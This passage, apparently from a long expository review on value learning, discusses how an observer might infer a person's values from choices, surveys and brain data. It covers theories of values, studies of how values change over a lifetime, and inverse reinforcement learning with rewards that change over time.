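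In the pessimistic scenario, the categories are so entangled that an algorithm can't separate them even with many examples. Anchoring looks like an error in calculation, while racial bias looks much more like a preference about people. Hindsight bias, which makes past events seem more predictable than they were, differs from both. An algorithm that had learned what a bias is from anchoring might classify racial bias as something the person values.

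One suggestion for reducing the number of examples is to compare what people do with what they approve of. If Mara approves of leaving the office on Friday but stays, the mismatch suggests a bias in either her approval or her conduct. But the method misses any bias that affects both. If she had learned from childhood both to overwork and to approve of it, her approval and conduct would match.

Language models trained on human text already attribute preferences much as people do. If a current model is given a story about a man who sets three alarms, sleeps through them all and curses himself, it will answer that he wanted to get up, even though nobody wrote out a theory of mind for it. This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the pessimistic scenario, in which no algorithm could learn the ordinary categories from examples.

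It doesn't show that a few examples are enough, because the models have been trained on an immense number of them. Novels, court reports and advice columns are full of phrases such as "she wanted", "he couldn't help himself" and "I knew it was a mistake", and each is a label that a person has attached to someone's behaviour. The number required may not matter in practice, because the text already exists.

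The labels may be wrong, because training corrects a model for mispredicting what people write about someone, but not for repeating their mistakes about that person. Where writers disagree, as they would about Mara's Fridays, the model can learn both opinions and has no further evidence about which is right. Models have also learned to label written descriptions, so they would need a way to connect those words to neurons before they could label a brain scan.

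A stricter test would remove the descriptions. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) proposes giving a language model only a decision maker's past choices and checking whether its recommendations suit their preferences in new problems. The researchers can check this because they know the preferences behind the choices. Nobody has a verified record of Mara's preferences to check against, so a model could pass this test and still mislabel her.

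### What in the brain could a value be?

Several researchers have tried to narrow the search by proposing what kind of thing in the brain a value is. The man in Watson's example, who sees no justification for his aversion to divorce, is a good test of these proposals because the aversion is presumably not one of his considered values.

The simplest proposals start from valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling. Peter Carruthers argued in 2018 that one brain system produces valence for everything from pain to grief, citing evidence that the same common painkiller dulls physical pain, social suffering and pleasure. He thinks valence represents things as good or bad without using the concepts "good" and "bad", much as an animal can tell thirty dots from forty without the concept "thirty". If he is right, a feeling can be mistaken. The man's aversion might represent divorce as bad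 when it isn't, and a scan of the feeling would not show whether the aversion was mistaken.

*Values, Valence, and Alignment*, an online essay, objects that Carruthers explains something simple in terms of something more complicated. It proposes that the brain constructs values out of valence. Many control systems each respond to a situation with a positive or negative number, the brain combines these into a total, and the person prefers situations with higher totals. In the earlier example of hyperbolic discounting, Mara's total would favour staying at home on Monday and saying yes to her manager on Friday, and the model gives no way to decide which day counts. The essay acknowledges that its model describes values at one moment and doesn't show how to find a person's best or ideal values. The man's aversion would be added to his total like any other response, so the model is an account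 of motivation rather than of considered values.

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) proposed that the brain groups situations that reliably lead to rewards under a concept and attaches a good feeling to it, after which the person cares about the concept for its own sake. Like shard theory, this traces values to past rewards. The feelings can spread, as when someone who is afraid of snakes refuses invitations to the zoo and later becomes anxious about any occasion that might lead to one.

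Sotala's proposal comes closer to considered values because it doesn't count every motive. Wanting and liking depend on different brain processes, and a person can crave something without enjoying it. Sotala gives priority to liking because, he argues, wanting without liking resembles a compulsion, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. It is also a debatable normative assumption, since Mara may value sitting up all night with a sick child without liking any part of it. Sotala could answer that she has a good feeling about being a devoted mother. He explains an addict's wish to quit similarly, as a bad feeling about being a drug user. But then the man has a bad feeling about divorce and perhaps another about being ruled by his upbringing, and the strength of the two feelings doesn't show which he would stand by. Sotala acknowledges that his framework doesn't fully explain why people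 act against their higher-order desires and isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions.

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks values are mainly linguistic concepts. In his account, which he calls speculative, the cortex learns concepts such as "loyalty" and "fairness" largely from what people say, much as a language model does. The brain's reward system then attaches good or bad feelings to these concepts, and people plan by asking themselves what someone with those values should do. Feelings also spread between concepts that often occur together. Millidge thinks this is how propaganda works and why people's opinions on unrelated political issues tend to correlate.

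This account explains Mara's weekends well. Her concept of family can guide her plans while habits formed through simpler rewards keep her at her desk, and an observer with a good enough scan might be able to tell the two apart. But the observer would find the value she professes. The man in Watson's example learned the word "wicked" from the people who raised him, and he may still associate it, and all its bad feeling, with "divorce". Millidge's theory would count that as a value unless the man had also changed his associations. Millidge doubts that anyone will find a coherent underlying system of values.

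*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises Armstrong's own proposal. He starts with partial preferences, which are simple comparisons such as "A is better than B", each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. Mara might compare a quiet Saturday with an angry manager while picturing only the next day, and compare two careers while picturing the next twenty years. Some partial preferences are about other preferences. Armstrong would combine all the partial preferences, starting at the highest level and letting each level influence how the one below it is combined.

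This works for the man if he has a higher-level preference not to be governed by his aversion, because the method would then discount the aversion however strong it was. But Watson's reply to Frankfurt applies here too, because a preference about preferences is still only a preference. A woman whose family taught her to be ashamed of ambition might wish that she didn't want a career, and a method that put higher-level preferences first would rank that wish above her ambition. Her brain might contain both the ambition and the wish in full detail, but giving the wish priority would be the observer's decision.

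## How much do people's values change over a lifetime?

A complete record of Mara's brain would describe her on only one day. To find out how long people's values last, researchers have repeatedly asked the same people the same questions, in one survey for up to 36 years. Adults' values generally change slowly, but their answers change much more. The main difficulty is telling whether a changed answer reflects a changed value.

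### What a changed answer can mean

Suppose Mara answers a survey every two years on whether she agrees that parents should put their family before their career. She agrees the first time and disagrees the second. The difference could be noise, if she misread the question or would answer differently from one minute to the next. It could be a temporary shift, if she had just started an exciting project and would agree again once it ended. Or she might have changed her mind for good.

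Two answers aren't enough to tell whether Mara changed her mind, but a third helps. If her second answer was a slip or reflected a passing mood, her third is about as likely to match her first as her second. If she changed her mind, the third should match the second. Researchers can't tell slips from passing moods when interviews are two years apart, because both are gone by the next interview. To separate them, they need interviews only days or weeks apart.

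Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this idea into a test by comparing two models. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, and every answer is that baseline plus some passing influence. In the active updating model, each answer is the previous answer plus some new influence, so whatever moves a person today also affects her later answers. Suppose that answers two years apart correlate at 0.6 under either model. The models then disagree about answers four years apart:

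| | First and second answers | Second and third | First and third | Weight on the second answer when predicting the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled dispositions | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Active updating | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Active updating, measured with error | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Under the settled model, any two answers share only the person's baseline, so their correlation doesn't depend on how far apart they are. Under the updating model, the first answer affects the third only through the second, so the correlation between the first and third falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The last column shows that a forecaster should weight a person's two earlier answers equally if dispositions are settled, and use only the more recent one if people update.

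Measurement error makes the two models harder to tell apart. In the bottom row, people's real opinions follow the updating model and correlate at 0.8 over two years and 0.64 over four, but a quarter of the variation in their answers is error, which multiplies every correlation by 0.75. The first answer then helps predict the third even when the second is known, because two unreliable answers give a better estimate than one. As a result, real updating looks like a mixture of the two models. Recurring errors can also make someone seem to have a fixed baseline, for example if they misread a question the same way every time.

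### Four years of American opinions

Kiley and Vaisey applied their test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, using data from people who answered three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They found no sign of updating on 75 questions (about 40%). For most questions, the weight on the more recent answer was between 0.5 and 0.6. The test also counts people as settled if they are what Kiley's later work calls vacillators, who have no firm opinion.

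One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been noise or temporary shifts, about half of the 257 would have repeated their new answer at the third interview. 147 did, which is 18 more than half, and Kiley and Vaisey concluded that less than 1% of the sample showed lasting change. The true figure is probably a little higher. The other 110 people went back to their first answer, so noise should account for about 110 of the 147 who kept their new one, leaving 37 people, or 1.6% of the sample. Lasting change was rare by either estimate, even though this question showed more updating than three quarters of the others.

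The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed updating at a time when leading American politicians were changing their positions on same-sex marriage. Opinion on legalising marijuana was also shifting in those years, but mainly because younger generations were replacing older ones. Updating was also more common for things that other people can see or help to maintain, such as going to church or belonging to a political party. A person who joins a church makes friends there who give her a reason to keep going.

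Age made a clear difference on 22 questions, and on most of these younger people updated their views more than older people did. For political ideology and whether most people can be trusted, the evidence of updating disappeared after age 30. Older people updated more on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not think about some of these matters until later in life.

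Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the comparison with a method that uses more of each person's answers. They analysed the original 183 questions separately for three groups of respondents, which made 536 sets of data, although they describe these as more than 500 questions. The settled model fitted better in 71% of the sets and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were unclear. Only three questions favoured updating in every group: reading a newspaper, going to bars, and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, because a gun bought one year is normally still in the house two years later. But the second study does not independently confirm the first, and splitting the respondents into smaller groups makes rare changes harder to detect.

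### What longer surveys add

Philipp Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used 428 measures from six surveys in five countries, and some of the surveys had followed people for decades. In Lersch's model, each person's answers fluctuate around a straight line that can slope up or down over the years. This model did best on 297 measures, the settled model on 112 and the updating model on none. Lersch concluded that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life.

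Most of the lines were nearly flat, so this contradicts the American results less than it seems to. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the average change in Lersch's data was about 0.07 standard deviations per decade. On a seven-point scale where people typically differ from the average by 1.5 points, that is about a tenth of a point.

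Both sides had been asking whether a question shows any lasting change at all. With enough people and enough years, the answer is nearly always yes. Edelmann and colleagues instead estimated how much change there was, combining both sides' surveys into a set of 609 measures. They divided the variation in people's answers as follows:

| Source of variation | Typical share |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between people | 55% to 70% |
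| Gradual change during the survey | 3% to 8% |
| Fluctuation and measurement error | 22% to 37% |

With fluctuation and error excluded, gradual change made up about 9% of the remainder for the median question and at most 26% for any question. It was largest for questions about particular leaders, satisfaction with life and personal finances, where what people were judging may itself have changed. Religious identity, views on gender roles and support for civil liberties changed least. Gradual change accounted for a smaller share among college graduates than among other people on more than 80% of the American questions.

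These shares understate how much people change over a lifetime. If a woman loses her faith at 30 and joins a survey at 40, the method counts her lack of faith as a stable difference between her and believers. A straight line also can't fit the path of someone who moves in one direction for ten years and then comes back, so part of that movement is counted in the bottom row. When Edelmann and colleagues dropped the last interview from each survey, the estimated share of change usually fell, which suggests the estimates would be higher with longer surveys.

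### Basic values in Germany and the Netherlands

Basic values are broader than opinions about abortion or public spending, and many researchers have thought that people form these values by early adulthood and then keep them. A basic value can change in two ways. If everyone came to care slightly more about security each year, the average would rise but people would still rank in the same order. If the people who cared most about security swapped places with those who cared least, the average would stay the same even though many people had changed a great deal.

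Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, looked for both kinds of change in two German surveys. One followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years. The other drew on 7,833 members of the general population over 26 years. Both used four broad groups of values from Schwartz's theory: conservation (order, tradition and security), self-transcendence (care for others), self-enhancement (success and power) and openness to change. The estimated averages moved like this:

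| | Activists, from about 28 to 46 (scale of 0 to 8) | General population without higher education, from about 21 to 45 (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 4.67 to 5.16 | 3.11 to 3.47 |
| Self-transcendence | 6.19 to 6.41 | 2.60 to 2.75 |
| Self-enhancement | 4.13 to 3.93 | 3.21 to 2.86 |
| Openness to change | 4.76 to 4.58 and back to 4.76 | 3.00 to 2.57 |

In the general population, openness and self-enhancement each fell by about 0.7 standard deviations, based on the spread of answers in 1990. That is nearly 0.3 standard deviations per decade, about four times Lersch's average. Age probably explains much of the difference, because these Germans were 21 at the start and changed most between their mid-twenties and mid-thirties. The activists, who were 28 at the start, changed less.

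The general survey had no questions about tradition or order. It measured conservation by how much people cared about having a happy relationship and children, and self-enhancement by how much they cared about succeeding at work and being able to afford things. So between 21 and 45, the average German came to care more about family and less about career, which is the change we imagined for Mara between 35 and 50. But the participants were all born within about 12 years of each other, so the effects of growing older are hard to separate from those of reunification and the 2008 financial crisis. Only 22% of them gave answers spanning the whole 26 years, so the averages at different dates come partly from different people.

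Individuals' scores changed more than the averages did. Among the activists, scores from interviews three and a half years apart correlated at between 0.48 and 0.69. In the general population, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.72 over gaps of two to nine years, and tended to rise as people got older. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that a person who scores higher than another on a value has about a two in three chance of doing so again next time.

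Much of this reshuffling is noise. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite studies in which correlations between people's earlier and later answers averaged 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. Few people change their basic values in six weeks, so most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation over that period must come from inconsistent answers. Dividing 0.56 by 0.75 to correct for this inconsistency gives a rough correlation of about 0.75 for the values themselves over one to two years.

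Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues attribute around 45% of the variation in the activists' scores to change within individuals, but people's own long-term trends explained only 3% to 6% of the variation among the activists and 5% to 10% in the general population. The rest of the change within individuals is mostly fluctuation with no lasting direction, much as Edelmann and colleagues found for opinions.

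Smallenbroek and Stanciu used 11 years of data on 10,860 Dutch adults aged 25 to 70. Participants rated how important various values were as guiding principles, and the researchers subtracted each person's average rating to show how much each value mattered to them relative to their others. Universalism, which covers equality and peace, gained importance at every age. Values changed more among younger adults and shifted towards social concerns in midlife. Men's and women's values already differed considerably by 25, then changed at similar rates. The state of the economy also affected people's answers, so some of the change had little to do with age.

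The direction of change varies from place to place. A New Zealand study that Smallenbroek and Stanciu review followed people for three years and found that concern for others and conservation both fell on average, although older people in the study rated both more highly than younger people did. Comparing age groups at one moment would have wrongly suggested that individuals' ratings were rising. Very large studies that question each person only once therefore call for caution. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) used 80,814 people's answers to an online quiz that matched them with *Star Wars* characters, and found more concern with security at older ages in adulthood. This difference could come from ageing or from the decades in which people grew up. The study also found that broad groups of values can hide opposite trends in the narrower values within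 them.

Some values are more stable than others, and a value's stability also depends on how much it matters to the person. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (2024), Lake, Bardi and colleagues asked 2,875 Australians to pick the most and least important values from many sets of five, and to do so again two years later. A value tended to be more stable among people who had given it high importance than among those who had given it little. Personality traits showed no such pattern. Being very organised, for example, was no more stable than being moderately organised. Lake and colleagues think that people act more often on their most important values, and that acting on a value strengthens it. Their sample was mostly middle-aged or older, and fewer than 40% of those who began the survey completed both rounds. If the result holds more widely,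 Mara's concern for her family is more likely to last if it ranks near the top of her values than if it matters only a little to her.

### Moral judgments from one week to the next

People's answers can change within days. When Boerstler and colleagues repeatedly asked people to choose between the same pairs of kidney patients, 10% to 18% of the answers on controversial pairs changed. A much larger share of people changed at least one answer. In the larger study, only 5 of the 52 people analysed were perfectly consistent on all six repeated pairs.

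For one controversial pair of patients, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency. They wavered most when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. A person might be indifferent between two such patients and have no reason to choose the same one every time, though the choice would still matter to the patients.

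Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session and used it to predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person on different days agreed on about 80% of pairs. Models of different people agreed on 73%, so participants agreed with themselves only slightly more than with each other. Part of the disagreement came from fitting each model to only 60 choices. Even an imaginary participant who followed one rule perfectly would have produced models that agreed on only 89% of pairs. The gap between 80% and 89% suggests that real people's ways of deciding varied from day to day.

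Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions spanning up to two weeks. Participants changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The models fitted to two sessions also agreed less when the sessions were further apart. We would expect this if people were changing how they decide, but not if their answers were only fluctuating around a settled way of deciding.

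Some participants used fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or grown tired of comparing eight characteristics sixty times in a sitting. Keswani and colleagues think a machine should follow changes that come from working out what matters and ignore those that come from fatigue, but people's choices don't show which is the cause.

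In a sacrificial dilemma, people judge whether someone should harm a few people to save more, for example by diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in which participants judged the same dilemmas twice, about a week apart. Between 8% and 20% of them reversed their judgment about whether the person should make the sacrifice.

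Most changes like these must be noise or temporary shifts. If 10% of people's moral answers changed permanently every two weeks, only about 6% would be unchanged after a year, and almost none after two. But when people are surveyed again after two years, their answers have a great deal in common with their earlier ones.

### Do people see change coming?

In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported that people expect to change less than they do. They asked more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68 to describe their current personality, values or tastes. Some also described themselves as they had been ten years earlier, while others predicted how they would be in ten years. The researchers compared, for example, the change that 18-year-olds predicted with the change that 28-year-olds remembered. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten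 years older remembered. Quoidbach and colleagues called this the end of history illusion, because people seem to think that their development has just finished.

The illusion may cost people money. In a smaller experiment, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier perform that week.

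This evidence relies on memory, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed, perhaps because it flatters them to think they have improved. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality using an American survey that tested the same people about ten years apart, and found that remembered change was close to measured change. But measured change includes noise. If answers have a retest correlation of 0.75, the average person will appear to move by more than half a standard deviation even when nobody has changed. People who rate their present and future selves in one sitting add much less of this noise, so the change they predict will look too small by comparison.

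A person can also expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose Mara thinks that in ten years she is as likely to care more about her career as to care less. Her best prediction of her future rating is her current one, so researchers using the method would record that she expects no change. They can avoid this by asking people directly how much they expect to change, though people may find that hard to judge.

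The long-running surveys suggest that expecting one's values to change little is a bigger mistake at some ages than at others. A 20-year-old who resembles the Germans born around 1970 is likely to be wrong if she assumes success at work will always matter as much to her as it does now. A 50-year-old who expects to keep her political views for another ten years will usually be right.

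## Why does change over time make values harder to infer?

Even a rare change can mislead an observer who assumes that a person's values stay fixed. Mara spent 10 of her 50 weekends at home in the year the observer recorded. Suppose the observer records a second year, in which she spends 40 of 50 at home. The observer now has twice as much evidence, but half of it may be about values she no longer has.

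### One estimate or two?

The noisy-choice formula turns the share of weekends at home into βΔ, which combines how much more Mara values home than work with how reliably she acts on the difference:

| Weekends used | At home | Estimate of βΔ | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both years together | 50 of 100 | 0 | −0.39 to 0.39 |
| First year | 10 of 50 | −1.39 | −2.08 to −0.69 |
| Second year | 40 of 50 | +1.39 | 0.69 to 2.08 |

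The pooled estimate is that Mara is indifferent between home and work, but she wasn't indifferent in either year. This estimate also has the narrowest range, so the observer would be most confident in the wrong answer. Estimating each year separately gets both years right, but each estimate rests on half the data. An observer who suspected changes within a year could use shorter periods, but each would soon contain too few weekends. At the first year's rate, 41% of four-weekend months would have no weekend at home, and for those months the formula gives an infinitely strong preference for work.

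Mara's change is easy to detect because it is so large. Separate estimates for before and after the change make her calendar about 235 million times as probable as a single estimate does. If she had gone from 20 weekends at home to 30, separate estimates would make it only about seven times as probable, and even that comparison would unfairly favor them because the observer can adjust two numbers instead of one.

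The pooled figure might still be the best forecast for her third year if she has a settled disposition near 50%. If she is updating instead, the best guess is that she will stay near 80%.

### New values or new beliefs?

Mara's behavior may also have changed without her values changing. Perhaps she used to think her children hardly noticed when she was away, and then came to believe they minded.

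Here is a simple version with β fixed at 1. Suppose that a weekend at work is worth 2 units more to Mara than one at home if her children don't mind her absence. If they do mind, being at home gains some extra worth, which she multiplies by the chance that they mind. At least three changes could then take her from 10 weekends at home to 40:

| What changed | Her estimate of the chance that they mind | Weekends at home if they convince her they don't |
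|---|---|---|
| Her belief about the children | Rises from 15% to 85% | About 6 of 50 |
| How much she cares whether they mind (from 1.2 units to 6.8) | Stays at 50% | About 6 of 50 |
| How much she values being at home for its own sake (up by 2.8 units) | Stays the same | About 34 of 50 |

The observer needs two more pieces of evidence to tell these explanations apart. Asking Mara how likely she thinks it is that her children mind would show whether the first is right. If the children then persuaded her that they were happy either way, what she did over the next few months would show whether the third is right. A fourth possibility is that she always valued home more and has stopped giving in to her manager. In that case, her Monday plans in the first year should already have been to stay at home.

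If only her belief changed, her considered values may have stayed the same, because those are the values she would hold with good information. If the children really do mind, the second year is the better guide to what she would have stood by in both years; otherwise, the first year is.

Economists have the same difficulty. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Many proposers offer half, and experimenters often took this as a sign that people value fairness. Manski works out what six kinds of proposer would offer, here with $12 to divide:

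| What the proposer wants | Expects acceptance to rise from 50% at $0 to 100% at $6 | Expects it to rise from 0% at $0 to 100% at $6 | Expects it to rise from 0% at $0 to 100% at $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much money as possible | Offers $3 | Offers $6 | Offers $6 |
| A good result for both players | Offers $6 | Offers $6 | Offers $8 |

Four of the six offer an even split, and two of those four care only about their own money. Someone who raised their offer from $3 to $6 might have become fairer, or might have started to expect more refusals.

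Economists have usually dealt with this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. Manski finds that implausible, because a teenager deciding whether to go to college would have to know how much it will raise her earnings, which labour economists still argue about. He recommends asking people to state their beliefs as percentages. An observer would have to ask Mara in each of the two years, because by the second she may misremember what she believed in the first.

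Observers can sometimes infer beliefs from choices if they already know what someone wants. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe how researchers inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve by assuming that the players wanted to win. An, Hu and Xiao (2018) recover both beliefs and preferences from choices, and apply their method to women's decisions about paid work. But as Rawat and Rust explain, a full account of a decision maker contains more unknowns than her choices can determine, so a unique answer always requires some further assumption. It is reasonable to assume that tennis players want to win, but no assumption about what Mara wants from her weekends is equally safe.

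Watching someone in different surroundings helps too. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions under which an observer can recover rewards that stay fixed over time. Rawat and Rust report a related result from the same work, that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards, apart from a constant. But people's surroundings usually change slowly. By the time Mara changes jobs or her children grow up, the observer has a second environment but can no longer assume that her values are the same as in the first.

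### Reward functions that change

Inferring rewards from behaviour is already ambiguous, and some methods make it more so by letting rewards change over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) shows that infinitely many sequences of changing rewards produce the same behaviour. An observer can pick any numbers for how good the future looks at each moment, and a formula then gives rewards that fit the behaviour.

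Their remedy is to choose the sequence of reward functions with the fewest changes. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each stretch for as long as one reward function can explain it, and it provably finds the smallest possible number of switches. Behaviour can change even when the reward function stays fixed. For example, Mara might work every weekend until she has paid off a loan and then stop, having wanted the same things throughout. The algorithm would find no switch there if its data included the loan.

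Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that rewards drift. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow developed it in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022) to study mice in a maze with 127 junctions and end points. The method estimates a few "goal maps", each of which gives a reward to every place in the maze. An animal's reward function at any moment is a weighted sum of the maps, and each weight changes by a small random step from one moment to the next. The algorithm alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights until neither changes much.

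Ten thirsty mice explored the maze in the dark for seven hours, with water at one end point. The method used 160 of their trips to infer two maps, one centred on the water and the other on the mouse's home. The water map had the most weight at the start of a trip, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For ten other mice, which weren't thirsty and had no water in the maze, the method found an "explore" map instead of a water map. In both groups, it predicted trips that weren't used to fit it much better than methods with fixed rewards did.

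Other researchers think animals switch goals suddenly. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* allowed for abrupt switches, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, by Ke, Wu and colleagues, let past behaviour influence them. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) added a small neural network that learns how much of the past matters. It was tested on a simulated traveller who becomes more likely to give up each time a barrier blocks the way, with a 15% chance after one barrier, 30% after two, and so on up to 90%. Predicting when the traveller will give up therefore requires knowing how many times it has been blocked, as well as its current goal. On the thirsty mice, the network found three goals (water, home and exploring) and predicted unseen moves better than Ke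 and colleagues' method.

Mara might also have changed her mind once enough events had added up, such as when she missed her sixth school play. If she changed her mind in one evening, a method that assumes gradual drift would produce a false estimate that she was nearly indifferent for a period before and after it. A method that assumes sudden switches would show a turning point that never happened if she changed gradually.

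An observer of Mara also has less data than the mouse studies did. Ashwood and colleagues needed more than a hundred trips, and they grouped similar trips from different mice, so they saw the same drift from water to home many times. Mara has gone through her second year only once. With so little data, the result will depend largely on what the observer assumes about how values change.

It is also unclear whether the mice's values changed. A mouse that always wants water when thirsty and rest when tired will head for the water and then for home. If the observer counts thirst as part of the mouse's situation, one fixed reward function might explain the whole trip. Otherwise, the rewards seem to change along the way. Similarly, an observer could describe Mara as someone whose values changed or as someone who always puts her children first when they need her, and her calendar is consistent with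 both descriptions.

### People who are still learning what they like

Mara might have valued weekends at home all along and taken a year to find out. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation. It gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before realising that she likes thrillers best. Meanwhile, a recommendation system estimates her taste from what she watches, without data on how much she enjoyed each film. The paper assumes that her real tastes are fixed and that she gets better at satisfying them, and it compares two models of how she improves.

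In the first model, her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero, and nothing else is known about how she learns. The system can then find her best option by assuming that whatever she chose last is best. If a single choice can add at most 1 unit of regret, this rule produces at most 1 unit more total regret than her own choices do.

But no method can reliably learn how she values the other options. Suppose she always stays at home. That is a perfect choice whether work is just as good to her as home or worthless. Any guess the system makes about the value of work will be wrong in at least one of these cases, and watching her for longer won't fix this. A helper couldn't tell from her favourite alone how much she would mind losing it.

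In the second model, she follows the noisy-choice formula, using her current estimates of what she likes, and those estimates approach the truth. The system can do better here by counting how often she has chosen each option and working backwards through the formula, and its average error shrinks towards zero. This works because she sometimes chooses options she likes less, and the system can infer how much less she likes them from how often she does so. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also conjecture, but have not proved, that some method could match her full pattern of choices with a total error that grows only as the square root of the number of choices.

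The guarantee holds only if Mara tries every option, her errors die away fast enough, and the system knows β. It also applies only in the long run. If she spent 10 weekends at home in her first year and 40 in every year after that, the share at home over the whole record would be 68% after five years and 74% after ten, still short of 80%. And if her values really changed, a system that assumed she was learning would treat her first-year choices as mistakes and her latest values as the ones she had always had.

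### Does choosing something make people like it more?

So far, the observer has only watched, but asking Mara to choose may itself change what she prefers. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let each choose one of two products to keep, and asked them to rate everything again. After a difficult choice between two similarly rated products, they tended to rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, in this case the discomfort of having turned down something good, which people reduce by deciding it wasn't so good after all.

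For more than fifty years, researchers used this design with adults, four-year-olds, people with amnesia and capuchin monkeys. In 2010 M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen proved that the design would give the same result even if nobody's preferences changed. The proof assumes only that ratings are right on average, that they contain some error, and that people's choices depend at least partly on what they prefer.

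For example, suppose a person rates products whose true scores are 6 or 8, equally often, and each rating is one point too high or too low. Two products that both got a 7 could each really be a 6 or an 8. In half of such pairs, one is a 6 and the other an 8, and she picks the 8. In the other half, the two are equal and she picks either. The chosen products therefore have an average true score of 7.5, and the rejected ones 6.5. When she rates them again, the chosen products will rise by half a point on average and the rejected ones will fall by as much. She likes every product as much as before, but her choices reflected differences that the first ratings missed.

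Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the experiment 10,000 times with fixed preferences. Ratings still changed clearly for difficult choices and almost not at all for easy ones, as dissonance theory predicts. Researchers had often treated this contrast as support for the theory, so the simulation undermined that evidence too.

A simple fix for this flaw is to add a control group that rates the products twice before choosing. Any difference between its two sets of ratings can't be an effect of choosing, because the choice came afterwards. In the example above, this group would show the same one-point gap, so a real effect of choosing would have to produce a larger one. In 2021 Hadar Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw and found that choosing still changed preferences, by about 0.4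 standard deviations.

Another remedy is to keep the choice from revealing a preference people already had. In one experiment, Tali Sharot and colleagues told people they were choosing between holiday destinations shown too briefly to see, but showed them only nonsense. People later rated the destination they thought they had chosen more highly, but not when a computer had chosen for them. This is good evidence because people can't reveal a preference between places they never saw. The experiment also resembles the choice blindness experiments. In response to Chen and Risen's criticism, *When Flexibility Is Stable* cites this study and the argument that the flaw matters less the more random people's choices are.

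Kanwal and Tran report that choosing changes preferences most often when they are weak or uncertain. An observer who asks Mara whether she would rather have her Saturdays or her overtime pay may therefore be most likely to change her answer when she is least sure of it. Her own weekends could have the same effect. If a few free Saturdays early in the second year made her like being at home more, those early choices would have caused part of the later change in her calendar. An observer who compared her ratings before and after she started staying home would have to allow for Chen and Risen's problem before concluding that her values had changed.

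### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A long interview is tiring and expensive, so some systems use active learning, which selects each question to be as informative as possible given the answers so far. If Mara has said several times that she would work for $200, asking about $300 would add little, so the next question is about $120, where her answer is still uncertain.

Active learning, which chooses each question based on earlier answers, can reduce the number of questions needed as long as a person's preferences stay the same. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* tests what happens when simulated people change their preferences after 10, 20 or 30 of up to 50 questions. Some began to decide by a single consideration, some began to weigh more considerations, and some switched to an entirely new set of weights. Before the change, active learning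 always beat random questions. Afterwards, the better of two active methods recovered quickly if there were five considerations to weigh. With ten considerations and a late change, both methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they were still choosing questions based on outdated answers.

Active learning also performed poorly when the simulated person's weights varied from one question to the next, usually losing its advantage over random questions. It did better when the weights were fixed and only the answers were noisy. An interviewer would therefore need to know why Mara's answers vary before deciding how to question her, though this is hard to find out without questioning her. Repeating some old questions and mixing in random ones would help the interviewer notice a change, but would make the interview longer.

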